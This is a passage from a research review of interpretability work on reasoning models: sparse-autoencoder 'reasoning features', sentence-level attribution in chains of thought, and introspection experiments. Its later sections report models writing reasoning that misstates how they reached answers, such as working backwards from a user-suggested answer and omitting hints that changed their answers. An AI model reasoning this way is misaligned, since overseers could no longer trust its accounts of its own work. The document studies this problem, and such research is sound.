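The simplest mechanism that could determine when a reasoning model backtracks is a single feature that is active while the model reasons and inactive otherwise. Several teams have reported candidates, many of them found with sparse autoencoders. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested hundreds of candidates and found none that tracked reasoning independently of the wording that usually goes with it.

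### More features than dimensions

A neuron is a single number in a layer's output. Most neurons don't stand for one thing, although they are the obvious place to look for a feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that the directions can all be at right angles as long as there are no more features than dimensions. With more features, some directions have to overlap.

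Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. It reads each feature by taking the dot product of its stored vector with that feature's direction, and counts negative results as zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active with strength 1, it reads 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half the true strength of each active feature. The arrangement works well only if the features are seldom active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks of this type, treats superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) as likely to carry over to real networks, but the exact geometry as much less certain.

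To try to avoid the problem, Bricken and colleagues trained models in which very few neurons are active at a time, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with an example of a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron is on in only one situation and about 0.69 if it is on in two, so training favours the neuron with the mixed meaning.

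### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition after training. It rewrites the activity x at a token as

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at this token, which can't be negative. The autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The first computes the strengths from x, and the second adds up the directions to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

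loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

if the directions all have length one. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how heavy it is. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at every token, and few of them would mean anything to a reader.

This objective does not depend on what the language model does with x afterwards. A feature can therefore improve the reconstruction without playing any part in the model's computation, so researchers have to check its effects separately. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

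### Features near "wait" and "hmm"

An autoencoder produces thousands of unlabelled features, so researchers need a way to pick out the ones that might concern reasoning. They usually compare each feature's activity on reasoning text with its activity on other text. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model whose backtracking Ward and colleagues steered. The autoencoder had 65,536 features, about 85 of which were active at a typical token.

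They first looked for words that are more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought than in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. From these they chose ten expressions: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then scored each feature roughly as

score = (its share of all feature activity near these words) − (its share elsewhere)

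"Near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. The full formula also lowers the score of a feature that responds to only a few of the ten words. Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Steering with some of these features improved the model's answers. Strengthening one "uncertainty" feature raised the score on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. But this was the largest of several gains on a small test. The researchers had also chosen most of the features they steered for their top results on MATH-500, one of the three benchmarks they then reported. In the first round, only nine of the 46 features raised the MATH-500 score by half a point or more, while eight lowered it by two to four points.

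The ten words themselves help the model reason. When Galichin and colleagues banned them, the model's AIME score fell to 20.0%, compared with an average of 48.6% when they banned ten random words instead. Since each word a model writes becomes input to later passes, losing "however" and "alternatively" could make it harder for the model to change course. But a feature that detects those words would score well even if it represented nothing about the reasoning around them.

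Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model. They found none of them on ordinary text and 4% of them on reasoning text, and concluded that the features emerge with reasoning training. But Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in the same base model. The results may be compatible, because the two teams examined different layers, and a direction averaged over many texts need not match any single feature in an autoencoder.

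### What a sparse code keeps

Ma and colleagues suspected that the penalty on active features itself favours words over reasoning. To explain how, they write a model's activity on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in most reasoning text, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other part, g, covers everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, including the phrasing and how the argument divides into steps. In the model, g is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. The average squared length of g is 1, and b scales it.

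They then give the autoencoder the best possible features, which are exactly these k directions. Without a penalty, it would reconstruct h perfectly. With the penalty, it can choose the strength z for each direction separately. If x is the amount of h along that direction, the best z minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|

In this simplified version, the strengths may be negative. The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if its magnitude is less than λ/2.

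Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so that every value moves 0.1 towards zero. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The varying part starts out as large as the cue on average, but it is spread over many directions. With 100 directions, the typical amount along each is 0.1, so about two thirds of them drop to zero and the rest shrink. With 900 directions, the typical amount is 0.033, and only about one direction in 370 remains nonzero.

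Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared size of what survives from the varying part is at most

b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

The quantity u is the threshold λ/2 divided by the typical amount along each direction. The table compares this limit with the exact average given by a formula in their proof.

| Directions (k − 1) | u | Upper limit on squared size kept | Exact average |
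| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The matching figure for the cue is 0.9², or 0.81, in every row, so the autoencoder keeps most of the cue and loses nearly all of the rest, although both were equally large in the original activity.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the K strongest features at each token instead of using such a penalty. With 900 directions and K = 10, such an autoencoder preserves at most 19% of the squared size of the varying part on average.

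In the theorem, v₁ can be any fixed direction, not only one that represents a word. If a model had one fixed direction for "this step needs checking", the autoencoder would keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The argument also assumes that the varying part is spread evenly. If reasoning consisted of a few kinds of step, each fairly rare and with its own direction, a sparse autoencoder would be well suited to finding them. Ma and colleagues say that the theory is meant to motivate their experiments, and those experiments have to test whether real features follow the cue.

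### Inserting words and writing counterexamples

The experiments covered six models and 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning texts or method of ranking features. The 14 main configurations used the following procedure.

1. Run the model on 1,000 pieces of reasoning text and 1,000 pieces of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and record the highest activation of every feature in each piece.
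2. Rank the features by the difference between their average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation. Keep the top 100.
3. For each of these features, find the tokens and short phrases that activate it most, insert a few of them into web text, and measure whether its activation rises.
4. Of the features whose activation doesn't rise, take all of them or a random 20, whichever is fewer, and have another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples.

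The inserted words had at least a small effect (0.2 standard deviations or more) on 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, and a large effect (0.8 or more) on 23–66%. In the other eight configurations, they had some effect on 43–96%. The simplest method, putting three tokens at the front of the text, was often enough. In the configuration that Ma and colleagues examined most closely, it had the largest effect in 70% of cases.

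In the same configuration, inserting words raised the features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning text. The medians were further apart, at 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so a few very active features account for much of the match between the averages.

For each feature in the last step, Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature detects and tried to refute the claim that it detects reasoning. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature strongly. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original examples. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

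Ma and colleagues ran this test on 248 features in the main configurations and 126 in the others, and none passed. The table shows the results for one feature from Gemma 3 4B.

| Text | Subject | Feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "First, I should consider the division itself" | Sharing 17 sweets between two children | Strongly active |
| "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" | Pumping up a tyre | Active |
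| "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind" | Sharing 17 sweets between two children | Almost silent |

According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects a person announcing their next step with phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". It activates on the tyre example, where nobody does any arithmetic, and stops activating on the sweets example when the narrator is removed.

Working out which tyre is low arguably takes a little reasoning, but some other counterexamples are harder to dispute. For example, another feature in the same model, which responds to "I" in "First, I need to", was active on a passage about someone who has run to work and has to catch their breath.

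The candidate features also depended heavily on which reasoning texts the researchers used. The researchers ranked features once with hard mathematics problems and once with general questions. In six Gemma 3 configurations, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. If the method mainly found features for reasoning in general, the lists should overlap much more.

As a smaller check, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features. None of them improved its answers.

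| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering two of the three features clearly harmed the model's performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. It is hard to compare this result with the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, because they used a different model and selected their features partly for good results. Ma and colleagues give little weight to steering results, whether good or bad. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often might improve its answers without representing any reasoning.

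### What the tests leave open

These results count against the specific claim that a single feature, chosen by comparing two kinds of text, represents reasoning and nothing else. Ma and colleagues say they haven't ruled out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Reasoning could also involve many features at once, or take a form that no single direction captures. For example, a model might store the result of a step in one place and the expected result in another. A mistake would then be a mismatch between the two, and there might be no single direction that is active whenever they differ.

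They also did not test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had kept. For the DeepSeek model, they used the same autoencoder but ranked its features by the difference between reasoning text and web text, which may produce a different list. Of the candidate features they found in that model, 77% responded to inserted words when they used one set of reasoning texts, and 59% did when they used the other.

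The criteria are also strict. To count as genuine, a feature must respond to reasoning but not to phrases that merely sound like it, and it must stay active when the reasoning is reworded. These are fair requirements for a feature that supposedly stands for reasoning, but a feature with a narrower role, such as representing the plan for the next step, could fail them and still be part of how the model reasons. The paraphrases often removed the first-person plan along with the original wording, so a feature representing that plan would be expected to stop activating.

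Ma and colleagues don't report trying the procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as one for a particular city, so it's unclear whether any feature can pass. If Gemini could also find counterexamples to a feature like that, the result of zero out of 248 would be evidence about sparse autoencoders, or about Gemini's skill at writing counterexamples, more than about reasoning.

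Another limitation is that the models read short extracts from finished chains of thought instead of solving the problems themselves. A feature that becomes active when a model detects a conflict with something it wrote 500 tokens earlier would be unlikely to show up in a 64-token extract. Researchers could look for such features by recording a model's activity while it solves problems, then comparing moments when it is about to correct a real error with moments when it writes "wait" for no apparent reason. Since "wait" would occur in both groups, the word alone could not explain a difference between them.

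### Convincing features from untrained networks

A feature that seems to have a clear meaning is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of those models with random weights. The copies had learned nothing, except in one version that had learned only the vectors for individual tokens.

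The researchers then scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It is then given new passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. The more often it is right, the more interpretable the feature is rated.

In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. The features scored close to chance when the researchers replaced every input token with fresh random noise, so the method can give low scores. One explanation is that ordinary text has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves enough of it for an autoencoder to find. If so, the descriptions may be accurate but describe the text rather than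 anything the network has learned to compute.

A different measurement did separate the trained model's features from those of the random copies. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one token or a few, however deep the layer. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. By a similar measure, many of the "reasoning features" look more like those from the random copies. Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each candidate's activity fell on the 30 tokens that activated it most. In their main configurations, 30% to 78% of the candidates had more than half of their activity on those tokens.

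### No unique list of features

Even if no feature in one autoencoder stands for reasoning, another autoencoder trained on the same model might contain one. The researcher chooses how many features there will be, and different choices give different lists. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied a version with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons, but they also trained versions ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a 2025 paper by Patrick Leask and colleagues, concludes that the method does not find a single correct set of parts comparable to the chemical elements.

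Whether a feature "exists" in a model seems to depend partly on how researchers trained the autoencoder used to find it. To search the base model, Galichin and colleagues trained another autoencoder on it, then adapted that autoencoder in two stages to the reasoning model and reasoning text. They changed the text first in one version and the model first in the other. Both versions ended with the same model and kind of text for which the original autoencoder had found all 46 features, but only 60% of the features reappeared in one version and 51% in the other. Galichin and colleagues suggest that adapting an old autoencoder, instead of training a new one, caused the losses.

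Autoencoders also fail to capture some of a model's activity. Galichin and colleagues first reported that their reconstructions accounted for 68.5% of the variation in the model's activity, then gave a figure of 84.2% in the version they published in 2026. If Ma and colleagues' theory is right, much of the variation in reasoning may be in the part that the reconstructions miss.

Similar problems arise with simpler concepts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of the best-known work on sparse autoencoders using an open Llama model. They could extract features and use them to steer the model, but the effects depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing between features on related themes.

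### Would a feature for belief do better?

The same problem arises with theory of mind. False-belief stories often contain words such as "thinks", so a feature chosen because it is more active on those stories might detect only those words. When Jamaa and colleagues chose individual units by a similar comparison, removing those units did no more harm than removing random ones.

Ma and colleagues' two kinds of counterexample would be easy to adapt to test a feature for false belief. The feature should respond to "Anna left, and then Ben moved the cake", which gives Anna a false belief about where the cake is without using a word for a mental state. It should not respond to "Anna thinks it's a lovely day", which contains the cue "thinks" although nobody is mistaken.

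The best evidence on belief tracking avoids part of this problem because Steele, Wen and Han chose sets of directions by their effect on the answer rather than by how active they were on stories about beliefs. The choice of stories can still matter, as it did for the pointer directions that Prakash and colleagues found.

Beliefs in these stories are also easier to study than reasoning. Anna's belief about the cup has a definite value, blue or red, so a researcher can replace one value with the other and predict how the answer should change. Reasoning is a whole process and has no single value to replace. Some steps within it do have one. In the arithmetic task that Lee and colleagues studied, for example, a result either equals the target or does not.

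## Can the written chain of thought serve as the explanation?

A reasoning model writes out its steps in ordinary language, so we might try to read the explanation from the text instead of searching for internal features. The text could be part of how the model reaches its answer, since each step becomes input for the next. It could also accurately describe what happens inside the network. The first can be true without the second, and there is better evidence for the first.

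### From tokens to sentences

The interventions that revealed the lookbacks explain one word of output, but a chain of thought is far longer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied traces that averaged 4,208 tokens, and the model could draw on all the earlier text when it wrote each token. A trace of that length contains nearly nine million pairs of an earlier and a later token, and few of these pairs would mean much on their own. The same idea can also be worded in many ways. A model about to convert a number to decimal might begin with "Alternatively" or "Let me try", and a comparison of tokens would treat these as different steps.

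Bogdan and colleagues therefore worked with sentences. A sentence is less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps, and their traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 10,000 pairs of sentences. They used 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, checking or expressing uncertainty (which included backtracking).

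### Which sentences change the outcome?

One way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model before and after the sentence, make it answer immediately each time, and compare the answers. Calculations score highest on this test. But an earlier plan may have made the calculation inevitable, and the test misses the plan's influence because the model couldn't yet answer when it wrote the plan.

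Bogdan and colleagues instead compared two sets of 100 reruns for each sentence. In one set, the model continued from just after the sentence. In the other, it restarted from just before the sentence and could write something else. They ignored restarts in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, and computed

importance = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

The sum runs over the possible final answers a. P(a) is the share of reruns that end in a without the original sentence, and Q(a) is the share that do so with it. Suppose 30% of reruns reach the right answer without the sentence, 80% reach it with the sentence, and all other reruns give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence that lowered the share of right answers from 80% to 30% would score 0.53, so a high score doesn't mean the sentence helped.

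Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

The reruns also show how one sentence affects a later one. In one trace, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It calculated 187 − 98 = 89, which raised the chance of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. This remark raised the chance that the model would go through each step again by 32 points. At least part of what triggered this reflection was therefore visible in the text. The checks didn't lead the model to the correct answer, 90, because it never found the 4 it had missed in the units column.

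### How later sentences use earlier ones

To see how earlier sentences exert this influence, Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few sentences far back in the text. The 16 most selective heads tended to favour the same sentences, mostly plans, checks and expressions of uncertainty. Disabling the 512 most selective of the model's 1,920 heads reduced its accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling 512 heads chosen mostly from the others in the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. The receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, although disabling that many heads does a lot of damage either way.

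Since attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model uses it, the researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. This method, called attention suppression, estimates a sentence's direct effect on each later sentence, while the reruns estimate its total effect, including any influence that passes through the sentences in between.

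| Measures compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Attention from receiver heads, and effect on later sentences in reruns | 0.22 |
| Attention suppression and reruns, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Attention suppression and reruns, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and reruns substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and the reruns are noisy. But with correlations this low, the methods would often give different answers about which sentences matter most in a particular trace.

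### Twenty bits or nineteen?

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplied five by four and got 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19.

The share of reruns that ended correctly fell as the model settled on 20, but rose sharply at a sentence that proposed converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. The table shows some of the sentences the model wrote at this point in other reruns.

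| Sentence written instead | Final answer |
| --- | --- |
| "Let me try converting the number to decimal first..." | Right |
| "Let me try converting the number step by step." | Right |
| "Let me think about the conversion process." | Wrong |
| "Let me think. The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110." | Wrong |

The last sentence contains the fact that solves the problem, but that rerun still ended with a wrong answer.

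In the original trace, the model converted the number to 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288) and so has 19 bits. The model noted the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, repeated the conversion, and suggested that leading zeros might not count. Attention suppression linked this suggestion to a much earlier sentence, in which the model had first questioned the answer of 20 and mentioned a leading zero.

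The model had written down two conflicting results and could compare them, so it didn't need another way to detect that its first calculation was wrong. How it compares them internally is still unexplained.

### Why this doesn't contradict the finding that reflection rarely corrects answers

*First Try Matters* found that reflection after a first candidate answer mostly confirms that answer. The high scores for backtracking in *Thought Anchors* need not contradict this, because the two studies measured different parts of the trace. *First Try Matters* started at the first candidate answer, while *Thought Anchors* stopped once more than 98% of reruns gave the same answer, which excludes much of the late checking that changes nothing. Even in the part that *Thought Anchors* kept, sentences labelled as checks tended to come late and have low importance.

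The stretches can overlap. In the base-16 trace, "20 bits" would probably count as a first candidate answer, which would make the later change to 19 one of the rare corrections. Such cases are more likely in Bogdan and colleagues' sample because they chose problems that the model often got wrong. Their measure also gives a high score to a doubt that leads the model from one wrong answer to another, or away from the right one.

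### Tracing each step to earlier steps

Reruns take a lot of compute, since a 144-sentence trace with 100 reruns per sentence needs 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, a method that uses less compute and keeps the written steps fixed.

1. Split the question and the trace into steps.
2. Remove one step, run the model over the remaining text, and record how probable each later step is.
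3. Repeat this for every step.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability of each step from the steps before it.

The linear model has the form

average log-probability of step t = constant + Σ (weight of step s on step t) × (1 if step s is present, 0 if not)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps, including the parts of the question. If removing "16³ is 4096" makes "6 × 4096 = 24576" much less probable, the first step gets a large weight on the second. The number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the model doesn't have to write anything new.

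Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. They scored each method by how well its weights matched the model's behaviour when steps were missing. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored up to 15–30% higher than the attention-suppression method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model, and up to 70–165% higher than asking a language model which steps mattered.

AttriCoT explains why the model wrote a particular step, but not how the solution would have ended without it. It can also miss steps that duplicate each other. In the base-16 trace, the model calculates 419,430 twice, so removing either calculation leaves the other in place, and both may get small weights. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent the fact that either calculation would have been enough.

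### "Carried the 1"

All these methods relate one piece of text to another. We need evidence from inside the network to learn whether the text also describes the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) obtained such evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its feed-forward blocks with a network of features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the results by changing features in the real model.

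When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but learned to add by developing whatever methods produced correct sums. Training did not require Claude's explanations to match the methods it uses.

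Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it can still be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases.

| Task | Written reasoning | What the features suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the square root of 0.64 | Calculates the root | The model does calculate it |
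| Find the cosine of 23423 | Claims to use a calculator | The model guesses |
| The same cosine, with a final answer suggested by the user | Appears to calculate the cosine | The model works backwards from the suggestion |

In the third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. In the square-root case, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

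The model does use the 0.8, multiplying it by 5 to get 4, but the text is misleading about where the 0.8 came from. The researchers couldn't determine why the model used the suggestion, because their method doesn't explain what an attention head attends to. They also estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

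Researchers can also test written reasoning without access to the network's internals by asking a question twice, once with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and an accurate account should mention the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

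*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models' reasoning traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had no clear relation to model size.

Young also used a second method, which counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other language models. The results depended on both the hint and the method.

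| The hint claims that | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases and three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

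The gap for the professor is large because the second method counted any statement that the professor believed something, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor's belief but appears to work out the answer independently would count only under the second method.

Different judging may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, too, and the model may have changed between the studies. The percentages are therefore hard to compare, but in both studies models often failed to acknowledge a hint that changed their answer.

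By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned hints 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Can a model notice a planted concept?

Hint tests show whether a model reports what it has read. To test whether it can report its own internal state, researchers need to change that state without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding vectors for 50 words, one at a time, to a Claude model's activity, using the same method as the capital-letters experiment described earlier. During each injection, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

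A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before writing the injected word and then identified the concept correctly. If it had written the word first, it could have inferred the concept from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported a thought. In one failure, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

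In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activity before that word, the model answered that it was intended. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

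These results show that a report can depend on internal activity, but not how much the model knows about that activity. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), finds that open models can detect a disturbance even when they can't reliably identify the injected concept, and that they tend to guess common, concrete words. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that used the prompt, rather than an injection, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

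*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that injections can also make models more likely to answer "yes" in general. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions and found no such effect in Opus 4.1. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by injecting a concept at one of ten positions and asking the model which one. Three models identified the right position 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

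The researchers also found part of the mechanism. One group of attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a disturbance, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When they reset the first group to its undisturbed state, the models reported positions less often, even if the later heads still carried the location.

Locating a disturbance may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences in the input of OLMo 3 32B at different stages of its training.

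| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, but the probe was right 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, so a disturbance leaves traces even without training. A trained model might only need to learn to read such a trace. The released model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0. This experiment doesn't show that the model can inspect its own reasoning, and the probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information.

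Models can also fail to report information that they have, so a model's denial is weak evidence about what its internal activity contains. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model even when its text denied any injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that some features in Gemma 3 27B produce "no" by default, and that other features suppress them when they detect an injection. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

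### When a self-report shares a cause with the behaviour

Planted concepts are artificial, and a report of how the model makes an ordinary decision would be more useful. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences. One character, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The model learned only from examples of choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much weight each attribute had.

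| Training step | Match between choices and true preferences | Match between self-report and choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. The model became good at choosing long before it could describe how it chose, although nobody trained it to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 matched pairs of models on new characters, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They estimated which internal components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters seem to have stored the preferences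 early enough in the network for the components that produce reports to use them.

This suggests a way to test whether a model's report is accurate or merely plausible. If one internal state causes both the decision and the description, changing that state should change both. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would probably fail this test. So far, Atkinson and colleagues have only shown that the test works for simple preferences they trained into the models.

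### Text as working and text as report

The model in the earlier example wrote both "17 × 4 is 68" and "I wasn't sure about that step" in its trace while working out 17 × 24. The first statement is part of the working if the model uses the 68 to get 408. We can test this by changing 68 to 67 in the text and seeing whether the total drops to 407. The second is a report about the model, so testing it would require changing the model's uncertainty instead of the text.

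Models don't always depend on the reasoning they write. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answer varied widely by task, and larger models may have relied on the text less than smaller ones. Some later research suggests that the text is more faithful on difficult tasks. This makes sense, because a model that can add 36 and 59 in a single pass doesn't need to write anything down. If it has to find a number's decimal value and then count its bits, it can write down the first result and use it in the second step.

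Even where the answer depends on the text, the text doesn't fully explain it. In the base-16 problem, the text before the turning point didn't determine that the model would try decimal conversion. In other reruns, the model continued the same text differently, partly because a program picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. To explain why decimal conversion was a likely continuation, we would have to look inside the network.

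The same test would work for theory of mind. A model that answers a false-belief question in one word writes out no reasoning first, so any explanation it gives afterwards can only be a report. A reasoning model might first write "Anna left before Ben moved the cake". If changing this to "Anna watched Ben move the cake" changes the model's answer, even though Anna still leaves before the move in the story, then the model relies partly on the written sentence to track her belief.

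## When does a successful intervention amount to an explanation?

Most of the evidence for lookbacks and routers comes from interventions that changed a model's answer in the way a proposed algorithm predicted. Such a result supports the algorithm only if a wrong algorithm could have failed the same test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost every wrong algorithm would pass if researchers could use any function, however complicated, to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activity.

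### One network, two algorithms

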